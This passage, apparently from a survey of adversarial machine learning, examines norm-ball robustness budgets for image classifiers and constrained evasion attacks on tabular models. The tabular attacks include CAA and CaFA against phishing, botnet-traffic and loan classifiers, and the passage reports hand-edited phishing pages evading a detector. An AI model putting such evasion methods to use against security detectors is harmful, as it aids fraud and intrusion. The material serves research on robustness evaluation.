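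The last condition requires $x^*$ to be a recognisable member of another class, so a 3 smudged beyond recognition does not qualify. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a model that is too invariant still classifies it as a 3.

A classifier can keep the same label under every small perturbation and still be useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No attacker can change its answer, yet it is wrong about every picture of any other class. The paper's more realistic case is a digit classifier that first turns each pixel fully black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. This makes it very robust in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because most small changes don't push a pixel across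 the threshold. But grey strokes just below the threshold can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, while the network receives the same thresholded input as before.

### Why no budget is right

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input $x$, all inputs of the same class are closer to $x$ than any input of another class:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever } \mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x) \text{ and } \mathcal{O}(x_2) \neq \mathcal{O}(x).$$

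Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that moves $x$ into another class, and let $x_2$ be the resulting picture. If the distance is misaligned at $x$, some picture $x_1$ of the original class is further from $x$ than $x_2$ is. A model can pass a test with a budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ and still get $x_1$ wrong, because the budget excludes $x_1$. If the budget is $\varepsilon^*(x)$ or more, it includes $x_2$, and a model must get $x_2$ wrong to pass. Both problems occur when the budget lies between the two distances.

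Tramèr and colleagues replaced the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an $\ell_2$ length of 19. Random noise of the same length, spread over the photograph, was imperceptible. If a robustness test allows all changes up to length 19, a robust model has to call the pineapple a goldfinch. A smaller limit avoids this but leaves out noise that nobody would notice.

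Any dataset with small objects will contain such cases, because covering a small object takes only a small change. The critical size $\varepsilon^*(x)$ also varies between pictures, so a budget low enough for a small bird in a large sky is lower than necessary for a bird that fills the frame.

Some norms reflect differences in meaning better than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to another 4 gave an image at a distance of 4.8 from the original, although it was still plainly a 4. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the noisy image was closer to its original (0.3) than the closest pair were to each other (0.76). Goodfellow therefore discouraged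 using $\ell_2$ and preferred $\ell_\infty$ for recognising objects in images.

### A perfect distance would already be a classifier

Replacing the norm with a distance aligned with meaning would be a remedy, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, one labelled picture of each digit is enough to build a perfect classifier. This nearest-neighbour classifier measures the distance from a new picture to each of the ten labelled ones and returns the label of the nearest. If the new picture is a 7, the stored 7 is closer than the other nine because the distance is aligned, and the same holds for every other digit. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two pictures with the same label and 1 between two pictures with different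 labels.

Anyone who could build an aligned distance to test a classifier would therefore not need the classifier. But alignment is a very strict condition. It requires every picture of a 7, however odd, to be closer to a given 7 than any picture of a 1 is. A robustness test needs only a neighbourhood whose members have the same label as the original input, and it need not contain every picture of the class. The lemma does not rule out building such neighbourhoods, or distances that agree with meaning more often than pixel norms do.

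### Digits that change class inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST to test whether real models make invariance-based errors. It was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models robust to large changes. They made their examples without using any model. For each of 100 test digits, they searched the training digits of other classes for a close match, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to six pixels, and stretching or slanting. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, they then moved each pixel of the test digit towards the matching digit, up to the maximum change allowed. For the $\ell_0$ norm, they grouped the pixels that differed into clusters and copied only the clusters needed to change the digit, about 26 pixels on average.

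One author also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Pictures | Share to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| Unmodified digits | 0% |
| $\ell_0$, made automatically | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3, made automatically | 21% |
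| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3, made by hand | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.4, made automatically | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.4, made by hand | 88% |

The 37% and 88% figures at the larger budget differ because of the search method. A person with an editor found many class changes that the automatic method missed, so the automatic figures probably understate how many digits have such a neighbour.

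Zhang and colleagues had trained a network with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, its answer matches the original label under every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically made examples with that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. But it agreed with the human labels on about 60% of them (Tramèr and colleagues give 60% in one place and 63% in another), and on 12% of the examples made by hand. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, which is wrong for many of the changed pictures the proof covers.

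Robust models did worse on these pictures than an ordinary network. On the automatically generated examples at budget 0.3 whose label had changed, the ordinary network matched people's labels 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at the same budget never did. This comparison used only about 20 pictures, but across a larger set of models, those trained with larger budgets also matched people's labels less often. Even training with budgets below 0.1 made models more vulnerable to invariance-based examples.

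Adversarial training also did not stop a network from misclassifying images whose pixels had changed a lot but whose meaning had not. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, by changing only the background around each digit, without limit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. When they instead drew a single line across the image at a random angle, it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

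A model can ignore changes that matter and still score well on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small artificial task. Each input has a feature $x_1$, equal to $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, whose sign is the true label. A second feature, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and has little to do with the label in general, but matches it, say, 99% of the time in the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ is right 99% of the time on that dataset, and no $\ell_\infty$ change smaller than 1 alters its answer. A change slightly larger than 0.5 can therefore reverse the sign of $x_1$, and with it the true label, while the classifier's answer stays the same. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature like $x_2$. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well in the dataset and survives large changes, but it does not determine whether a digit is an 8.

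This suggests training on data in which such accidental clues vary. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits, and the resulting models agreed with people more often. Those trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Are ordinary budgets too small to matter?

A budget of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, whereas tests on colour photographs usually allow four or eight. Changes as small as those may never reach another class. Measurements in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) seem to support this. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, and without a few duplicate or very noisy pictures, the gap is 0.180 and the budget is 0.005.

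Such gaps between classes allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose pictures of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier assigns a picture to the class that contains the nearest point. Changing a picture by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still assigns it to the same class. For these datasets, accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible in principle at ordinary perturbation budgets.

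The measurements cover only pictures already in the datasets, however, and an attacker can make new, meaningful pictures that fall in the gaps between classes. In MNIST, the closest training digits from different classes are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them cannot overlap, and a budget of 0.3 is safe by this measure. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues changed 100 digits by that amount, people gave 21 of them a new label.

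Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same conflict exists for photographs but was not yet visible, because nobody could train photograph classifiers with more than slight robustness. They cite earlier work in which an $\ell_\infty$ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class, and in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also point to defences that aimed for a budget of 32/255. These changes are all well above the usual budgets, so in 2020 their argument was partly a prediction.

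Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their network tops RobustBench with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. AutoAttack made it fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, and three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. A picture counted as valid if two of these four chose the original label, or if one of the three people chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, and leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

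In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice because the attack had produced a fairly clear object of another class. The rest showed no clear object. CIFAR-10's low resolution alone does not explain this, since people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals.

The figure of 727 is a rough estimate because there were only three human judges, all from the team. The study also bears on only one part of Tramèr and colleagues' argument. It shows that the true label can change within an ordinary budget, but in these pictures the network's answer had changed too, so the usual test makes the network look worse than it is. Invariance-based errors would be among the 7,371 pictures that the network got "right", and Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would classify all of those correctly.

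*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) measured how easily changes to larger photographs alter the category people choose. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and insect. Changes designed to fool an ordinary network had little effect on their answers. When the changes were designed to fool an adversarially trained network and had an $\ell_2$ length of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Changes designed to steer people towards a category chosen in advance succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

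So adversarial training seems to make a network respond to changes that also mean something to people, and attacks on the best models are the most likely to produce invalid pictures. But a change of length 30 is about five times as long as the usual ImageNet budget of four levels for every channel value, so the experiment doesn't show that the usual budget changes labels. The more evident fault at that budget is that the ball leaves out small shifts, changes of lighting and much else that people ignore.

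*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) questions whether robustness to small perturbations is the right goal. A line drawing over a photograph changes few pixels but can show something anyone would recognise. A model that sees as people do should respond to the drawing, so it should not be robust to every small change.

### Robust models and human categories

If adversarial training makes models respond to meaningful changes, robust models might divide up pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and searched for a picture that one classifier confidently assigned to the first class and the other to the second. The pictures came from BigGAN, which generates images from a list of numbers, and the search adjusted those numbers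 to produce 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes, so ten people judged each picture.

On pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, each classifier agreed with the participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time, so the participants were not guessing. Even on pictures where all ten judges agreed, the classifiers' agreement with them stayed near 50%.

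The average over all four classifiers has to be 50% by design, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagree and each human choice matches exactly one of them. But one classifier could still have matched people's choices far more often than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's predictions, that model scored at least 85.5%. None of the four stood out in this way. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust models did not agree with people detectably more often.

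BigGAN generated these pictures from scratch, so they lie outside any norm ball that the classifiers' robustness figures cover. As Reznik and colleagues acknowledge, the pictures reveal no failure inside those balls. The experiment tests how the models categorise pictures in general, and adversarial training does not specify where the boundary between lion and race car should run far from any training photograph.

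### Why should an attacker stay close to the original?

So far the attacker has always had to start from a given picture and stay near it. Gilmer and colleagues ask which real attackers work under this rule. They distinguish five settings, from the most restricted to the freest:

| Setting | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with a change that no person can detect | They found no convincing one |
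| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain content or function | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
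| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

In the pay-per-view case, the attacker does have a fixed starting point, because the audience wants to see that particular match. But nobody needs to mistake the copy for the original, so even a recording of a television screen will do. (Researchers working on text later adapted these settings to sentences.)

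The norm ball comes closest to the most restricted of the settings that Gilmer and colleagues describe, which is the only one for which they found no good example. Papers on defences often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, and that the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

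Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unchanged inputs until the model gets one wrong. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of unchanged pictures, so such an attacker would need about 16 tries on average. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unchanged inputs. They conclude that such a defence should count as making a system less secure unless its designers can argue otherwise for a particular use.

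Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with this last point in one of its sections. He argues that security depends more on how easily an attacker can find errors, repeat them and transfer them to other models than on how many errors there are. The right balance then depends on how often attacks occur. In one ImageNet comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker of the kind tested.

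### The norm ball as a research game

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow defends the norm ball as a toy game for basic research, not on security grounds, and agrees that real attacks will not stay inside it. The norm ball is meant to supply labels for pictures that are in no dataset. Each picture takes the label of a nearby labelled one, so nobody has to label it by hand.

On this account the changes need not be invisible, and Goodfellow considers it a common misconception that they must be. The budget should be the largest that leaves every picture's true class unchanged, so that the test covers as much of the space of pictures as possible.

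The MNIST study is a more serious problem for this defence than the lack of realistic attackers, because a research game needs correct labels even if it doesn't need a real attacker. At a budget of 0.3, the game assigns many digits the wrong label. Under Goodfellow's own rule, the budget would then have to be smaller, which would mean testing fewer pictures.

Goodfellow was also disappointed that the best defences were trained directly on the game and were not robust beyond it. He had hoped that a simple, general method would win the game and work equally well on pictures outside the ball.

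Researchers still disagree about the norm ball. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers work on well-defined norm balls a useful exercise, but notes that the size of a change to malware may not matter as long as the program still causes harm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) calls the limit on the size of changes restrictive and misleading, and argues that tests should include larger, visible changes that don't alter the correct label.

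In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe robustness within a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for general robustness. They value it because it let researchers compare methods quantitatively, and they note that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved. The condition is necessary only when the budget is too small to allow changes that alter the correct label. On the hand-altered digits at budget 0.4, a model had to violate the condition to give the answer most people gave.

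## Tabular records: which changes are possible

Clipping pixel values to their allowed range keeps a changed image valid, but nothing that simple works for tables. A row describes something in the world, such as a loan, a web page or a patient, and most combinations of column values describe nothing that could exist. An evaluator therefore has to work out whether a change is possible before measuring how large it is.

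### An image attack on a loan application

The entries in a record, called features, come in several types. A continuous feature, such as income, can take any value in a range. An integer feature, such as the number of open accounts, takes only whole numbers. A binary feature is a yes or a no, stored as 1 or 0. A categorical feature, such as type of employment, takes one value from a list with no natural order. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would impose an order on them, so inputs to neural networks often use one-hot encoding instead, which gives each category its own 0/1 column and puts a 1 only in the column that applies.

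Take an invented loan application. Suppose that the model rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, and that an attacker takes one step of the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.5. Each column moves by half its range, followed by clipping. In the original units, the result might be:

| Column | Permitted values | Original | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 0 to 200,000 | 42,000 | 142,000 |
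| Open accounts | whole numbers, 0 to 20 | 7 | 17 |
| Total accounts | whole numbers, 0 to 40 | 12 | 0 |
| Loan term in months | 36 or 60 | 36 | 48 |
| Owns a home | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Employed | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unemployed | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Year of birth | whole numbers, 1940 to 2005 | 1990 | 1957.5 |

The model can score the new row and might approve the loan, but nobody could submit such an application. The home ownership column should be 0 or 1 but contains 0.5. The lender doesn't offer the loan term, and the row lists 17 open accounts but a total of zero accounts. The employment columns contain 1 for employed and 0.5 for self-employed, and rounding the 0.5 up would put the applicant in two categories at once. The year of birth is also different, and applicants can't change when they were born.

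Reducing the budget to 0.01 would not help, because home ownership would become 0.01, which is as impossible as 0.5. For a binary column, the original value is the only possible one in an $\ell_\infty$ ball with any budget below 1.

### Conditions on a valid neighbour

A changed record has to meet five conditions before it can count as something that could occur:

1. **Type.** Integers stay whole, binary features stay at 0 or 1, and each one-hot category has exactly one column switched on.
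2. **Range.** Each value lies between the lowest and highest that its column allows.
3. **Unchangeable features.** Values that the attacker has no way to alter, such as a date of birth or a blood group, stay as they were.
4. **Direction.** Some features can move only one way. An attacker may be able to add network connections, for example, but not undo those already made.
5. **Relations.** The columns agree with each other, so open accounts don't exceed total accounts, and a total debt equals the sum of its parts.

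Types and ranges can be checked one column at a time, much as clipping limits each value separately. Checking whether a feature was allowed to change, and in which direction, also requires the original record, and the answer depends on who the attacker is. Relations between columns are the hardest to satisfy because changing one column can make the value in another incorrect.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, write $\Omega$ for the full set of conditions and $x' \models \Omega$ when a record $x'$ meets them all. The neighbourhood is then the part of a norm ball that survives the checks:

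$$N(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ x' \models \Omega\}.$$

Their language for relations allows arithmetic on features, comparisons, "and" and "or". For a dataset of loans from the company Lending Club, one condition is

$$(\text{term} = 36 \ \lor\ \text{term} = 60)\ \land\ (\text{open accounts} \le \text{total accounts}).$$

A formula can also refer to a feature's original value, so the rule "connections may not decrease" can be written as new count ≥ original count.

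The choice of these conditions can be debatable. For the loans, Simonetto and colleagues set each feature's range to the lowest and highest values in the training data, so an honest applicant with an income above that range would fail the check. They also kept 19 features fixed because the lender, not the applicant, controls them.

Many studies check only some of the conditions. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies, of which 38 enforced types or ranges, 33 kept unchangeable features fixed, and 28 enforced relations. Only 13 did all three, so in the other 40 an attack could succeed with a record that breaks a kind of rule the study never checked.

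A record can meet all five conditions and still not be a valid neighbour, because its true label might have changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Such an applicant could well exist, and a lender might be right to refuse the loan. Only 6 of the 53 studies explicitly considered whether the label stays the same. A phishing page keeps its label as long as it still tricks people into giving up their passwords. For the Lending Club data, the label is whether the borrower repaid, and nobody can observe that for an application made up for an attack.

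### Feature space and problem space

A phishing detector of this kind takes as input only a row of numbers that software computes from a web page, such as the length of the page's address and the share of its links that are empty. The page belongs to the problem space, the set of real objects, and the row belongs to the feature space. The two spaces are almost the same for photographs but very different for web pages, because many different pages give the same row and some rows come from no page at all.

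An attacker who changes the row must then build a page that matches it, which isn't always possible. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attack on a page that imitates Google produces a row where 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other websites. Each percentage is possible by itself, but an empty link leads nowhere, so it can't also lead to another site. The same row has a value of 0.5 for whether the page uses a "mailto" link (one that opens an email program), when the value can only be 0 or 1.

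A program can reject this row if someone has written down the rule about links, but a row that satisfies every written rule may still break one that nobody thought of. Even when a page matching the row exists, it may no longer look like Google or collect passwords, in which case the attacker has no use for it.

An attacker can avoid the problem by editing the object itself. Biggio and colleagues in effect did this by allowing only additions to PDF files. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that each kind of object then needs its own attack, because a method for editing PDF files does not work on web pages or loan applications. Feature-space attacks work on any table, and much of the research has tried to make their results more realistic.

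### Penalties, repairs and genetic search

Types, ranges and frozen features are fairly easy to enforce during an attack by rounding, clipping or simply leaving a column alone. Relations need more work. One approach is to turn each relation into a penalty, a number that is zero when the record satisfies the relation and grows as the record moves further from satisfying it. For the loan condition above, the penalty is

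$$\min(|\text{term}-36|,\ |\text{term}-60|) + \max(0,\ \text{open accounts} - \text{total accounts}).$$

An "or" becomes a minimum, since satisfying either side is enough, and an "and" becomes a sum. The impossible application in the table has a term of 48, 17 open accounts and a total of 0, so its penalty is $12 + 17 = 29$. The original application has a penalty of 0.

Constrained projected gradient descent, CPGD, subtracts the penalties from the usual loss:

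$$\mathcal{L}(x', y) = J(\theta, x', y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x', \omega).$$

The attack then uses gradient ascent to increase this combined loss, much as PGD does with the ordinary one. The loss rises when the model moves towards a wrong answer or the record gets closer to being valid, and these two goals often conflict. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues on 20 combinations of model and dataset, CPGD never lowered accuracy by more than 4.9 percentage points, and it had no effect on any of the five models on the loan data.

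They suspected that the attack was weak and the models were not especially robust, so they built a stronger version, CAPGD. It uses the shrinking step size from Auto-PGD and starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. After every step, it also repairs any column that must satisfy an equation by computing the right value and writing it in. This is needed because, if a column must equal one feature divided by another, gradient steps may bring it very close to the right value without reaching it, leaving the record invalid.

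With these changes, accuracy on the loan data fell from 68.3% to 0.2% for one network, RLN, and from 67.4% to 6.3% for another, TabNet. When Simonetto and colleagues switched off the repair, TabNet's accuracy fell only to 30.4%. On the other datasets, the repair made almost no difference.

CAPGD still found no adversarial examples on CTU, a set of network-traffic records with 360 constraints, so Simonetto and colleagues combined it with a genetic search, MOEVA. MOEVA keeps a population of changed records, mixes and mutates them, and selects those that do best on three goals: a low score for the correct class, a small change and a low total penalty. It needs only the model's output scores. The combined attack, called the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), first runs CAPGD, which is fast and gradient-based, and then uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. The table gives the lowest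 and highest accuracy among the five networks.

| Dataset | Features | Relations | Clean accuracy | After CAPGD | After CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing addresses) | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 10.9–72.6% | 8.9–58.0% |
| LCLD (Lending Club loans) | 28 | 10 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| CTU (botnet traffic) | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| WIDS (intensive-care patients) | 186 | 30 | 72.3–79.7% | 10.2–65.1% | 5.3–63.8% |

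Simonetto and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered record satisfied every listed constraint, lay within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of the original and was misclassified. They attacked only records in each dataset's critical class, such as phishing addresses and loans that went bad, so these accuracies don't cover the harmless class.

The figures are upper estimates, as with images, and some are probably much too high. On CTU, the accuracies of two networks fell from 94.0% and 40.8% to zero when the genetic search ran for ten times as many rounds. The loan results also point to missed errors. When the budget rose from 1 to 5, the measured robust accuracy of a network called STG rose from 38.5% to 48.9%, but its true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the larger neighbourhood contains everything in the smaller one.

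### CaFA and constraints learned from data

CAA needs a person to write down the relations. CaFA (Cost-aware, Feasible Attacks) instead extracts them from a table of ordinary records. It works in three stages.

**Mining.** CaFA looks for denial constraints, a form of rule from database research. A denial constraint lists statements about a pair of records that cannot all be true together. To rule out the impossible phishing page, take as $x^0$ a real page on which 90% of links are empty and 10% lead to other sites. No page can have a larger share of both, so

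$$\neg\,\big(x.\text{empty} > x^0.\text{empty} \ \land\ x.\text{external} > x^0.\text{external}\big).$$

The row with 100% and 20% breaks this rule. The mining program FastADC searches for such rules and allows a violation rate of up to 1%, so that a few malformed records don't eliminate a useful one. CaFA then ranks the rules and keeps the best, each with one or more real records to compare against.

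**Perturbing by feature type.** CaFA uses TabPGD, a version of PGD that makes the step for each numerical feature proportional to that feature's range. TabPGD rounds integer features to the nearest whole number and leaves continuous features unrounded. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients of the one-hot columns over successive steps and switches to the category with the largest total, so exactly one column is always on. An optional procedure keeps the number of changed features low by running the attack repeatedly and freezing the least useful feature each time.

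**Projecting with a solver.** The perturbed record may still break some of the mined relations. CaFA passes it to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. Z3 may change up to half of the features, and CaFA looks for the smallest number of changes that satisfies the relations. The new values can undo the attack, so CaFA has to check that the model still misclassifies the record.

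Projecting onto a set of logical rules requires a search that may fail, whereas projecting onto a norm ball takes one line of arithmetic. Ben-Tov and colleagues identify this step as the main bottleneck in CaFA's running time.

They tested CaFA on 10,000 web pages, 45,000 records from a bank's marketing campaign and 32,500 records from Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income. An attack succeeded only if the altered record fooled the model and satisfied all the mined constraints. On all three datasets, CaFA succeeded more often than PGD, CPGD and MOEVA, and its successful records differed from the originals in 15–30% of their features on average. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses AutoAttack-style searches for images but CaFA for the same three datasets, to keep the inputs valid.

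CaFA's constraints cover types, ranges and relations, but they don't mark any feature as one the attacker can't change. An ordinary table of people doesn't show that a person can change jobs but not birth dates, because both vary from row to row.

### How good are mined constraints?

A set of rules can fail by rejecting real records or by accepting impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested for both failures on the bank data. They counted how many unseen real records satisfied the mined rules. They then took records that passed, broke one of four relations that people had identified by hand, and counted how often the rules rejected the altered records. One of these relations is that a client whom the bank had never contacted before cannot have a known outcome from an earlier campaign.

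| Constraint set | Number of constraints | Real records accepted | Broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, set used in CaFA | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |
| Valiant's method | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |

So whether a change counts as feasible depends on the rule set. Nearly every broken record passes with 100 rules, while an attack must avoid so many combinations under 3.5 million rules that most real clients would fail too. The set of 5,000 is a reasonable compromise, but it lets through a quarter of the broken records and rejects more than a tenth of the real ones.

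The best way to test whether a change is possible is to make it to the real object. Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 recent phishing pages that their detector caught, ran several attacks on the pages' features, and tried to edit the pages by hand to match the results. With the best versions of CaFA, they could make the edits and evade the detector for about 55% of the pages. Ordinary PGD did much worse.

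However, CaFA did as well without the mined relations, provided that it kept the number of changed features low. The mining program had found coarse rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but had missed subtle dependencies between different shares of links. The rule in the example above is easy to express as a denial constraint, but a program won't necessarily find it. Eleven pages are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a record that satisfies thousands of mined rules isn't necessarily easier to build.

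### Do constraints make models safer?

If an attacker must obey rules, some attacks become impossible. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) studied how much protection such rules give. They learned the rules with a method from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, listed in the fourth row of the table above. It starts with a large set of candidate rules and deletes each one that a real record breaks. With too few records, many false rules survive. In the extreme case, the rules accept only the training data, and the only adversarial examples left are training records that the model already gets wrong. To avoid making the test this easy, they used the most permissive version of the rules.

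Even so, at most 60.0% of the changed records in the phishing data both satisfied the rules and fooled the model, and Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that such constraints make models considerably more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with the same kind of rules, and their CaFA attack reached 87.6%. Standard PGD with better settings, followed by projection, reached 67.1%, so part of the earlier shortfall came from the way the attack was run. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to how CaFA handles different feature types and to its changing as few features as possible during projection.

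The two results conflict less than they seem to. A constraint can only remove inputs from the neighbourhood, so adding one cannot lower a model's true robust accuracy. Sheatsley and colleagues were right that constraints can help the defender. But constraints also make adversarial examples harder to find, so a low success rate may only reflect a weak attack. CaFA showed that many adversarial examples remained on the phishing data despite the constraints.

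The 87.6% is also an unreliable measure of real danger, because some of CaFA's successes under Valiant's rules may well describe web pages that nobody could build. On the bank data, those rules caught only 7.9% of deliberately broken records, and Ben-Tov and colleagues report similar findings for phishing.

Constraints can also be added deliberately as a defence. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a method that adds binary features, each computed from existing ones by an "exclusive or" rule. Real records satisfy these rules automatically, but an attack that ignores them is likely to break them. An attacker who knows the rules can include them in the search, so the protection may depend partly on keeping them secret.

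*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* by Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) shows how misleading an evaluation without constraints can be. They attacked CatBoost, a classifier made of decision trees, on 1,000 records of network traffic with four original features. Without constraints, one of their attacks, a hard-label method designed for images called HopSkipJump, changed the model's prediction on 81.8% of the records, but it put values as high as 247,739 into the 0/1 columns for the state of a connection. When they rounded integers and kept only the column with the largest value in each category, the rate dropped to 42.9%.

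Validity does not necessarily protect this model. Another of their attacks, A2PM, changed 89.2% of the answers. A2PM was made for tables and picks its changes from valid categories and limited numerical steps, whereas HopSkipJump's constrained version repaired each record only after the search ended. As with the image attacks that Shirian and colleagues capped, fixing the result afterwards can undo much of what the search achieved. Silva and colleagues checked types and categories but left relations between features to future work, so even A2PM's successes may include impossible traffic.

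### Attacks on tabular foundation models

Most models for tables learn from one table. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, instead trains in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. The user then supplies some labelled rows, called the context, and a new row, and the model predicts the new row's label without further training.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests two of these models against CAA, using the types, ranges, frozen features and hand-written relations from three of the datasets above. The attacker could see the model's parameters and context but could change only the new row. The table compares the two models with XGBoost, a popular classifier built from decision trees, and with STG, the most robust of the ordinary networks.

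| Model | Loans: clean → CAA | Phishing: clean → CAA | Patients: clean → CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

Pretraining on synthetic tables did not make the foundation model more robust than XGBoost, and STG was far more robust on all three datasets. An attacker can exploit this weakness without access to the foundation model. On the loan data, Djilani and colleagues made adversarial records for an ordinary network called VIME and gave them to TabICL, whose accuracy fell to 8.8%. This is slightly lower than its accuracy under the direct attack, so the direct attack must have missed some valid neighbours that TabICL misclassifies.

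In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN compares more favourably with XGBoost. It had the higher average score across 49 classification datasets under all eight manipulations tested, though one of the differences was within the margin of error. Some of these manipulations corrupt the labelled context, so the result concerns a different threat from a search for the worst version of a single new row.

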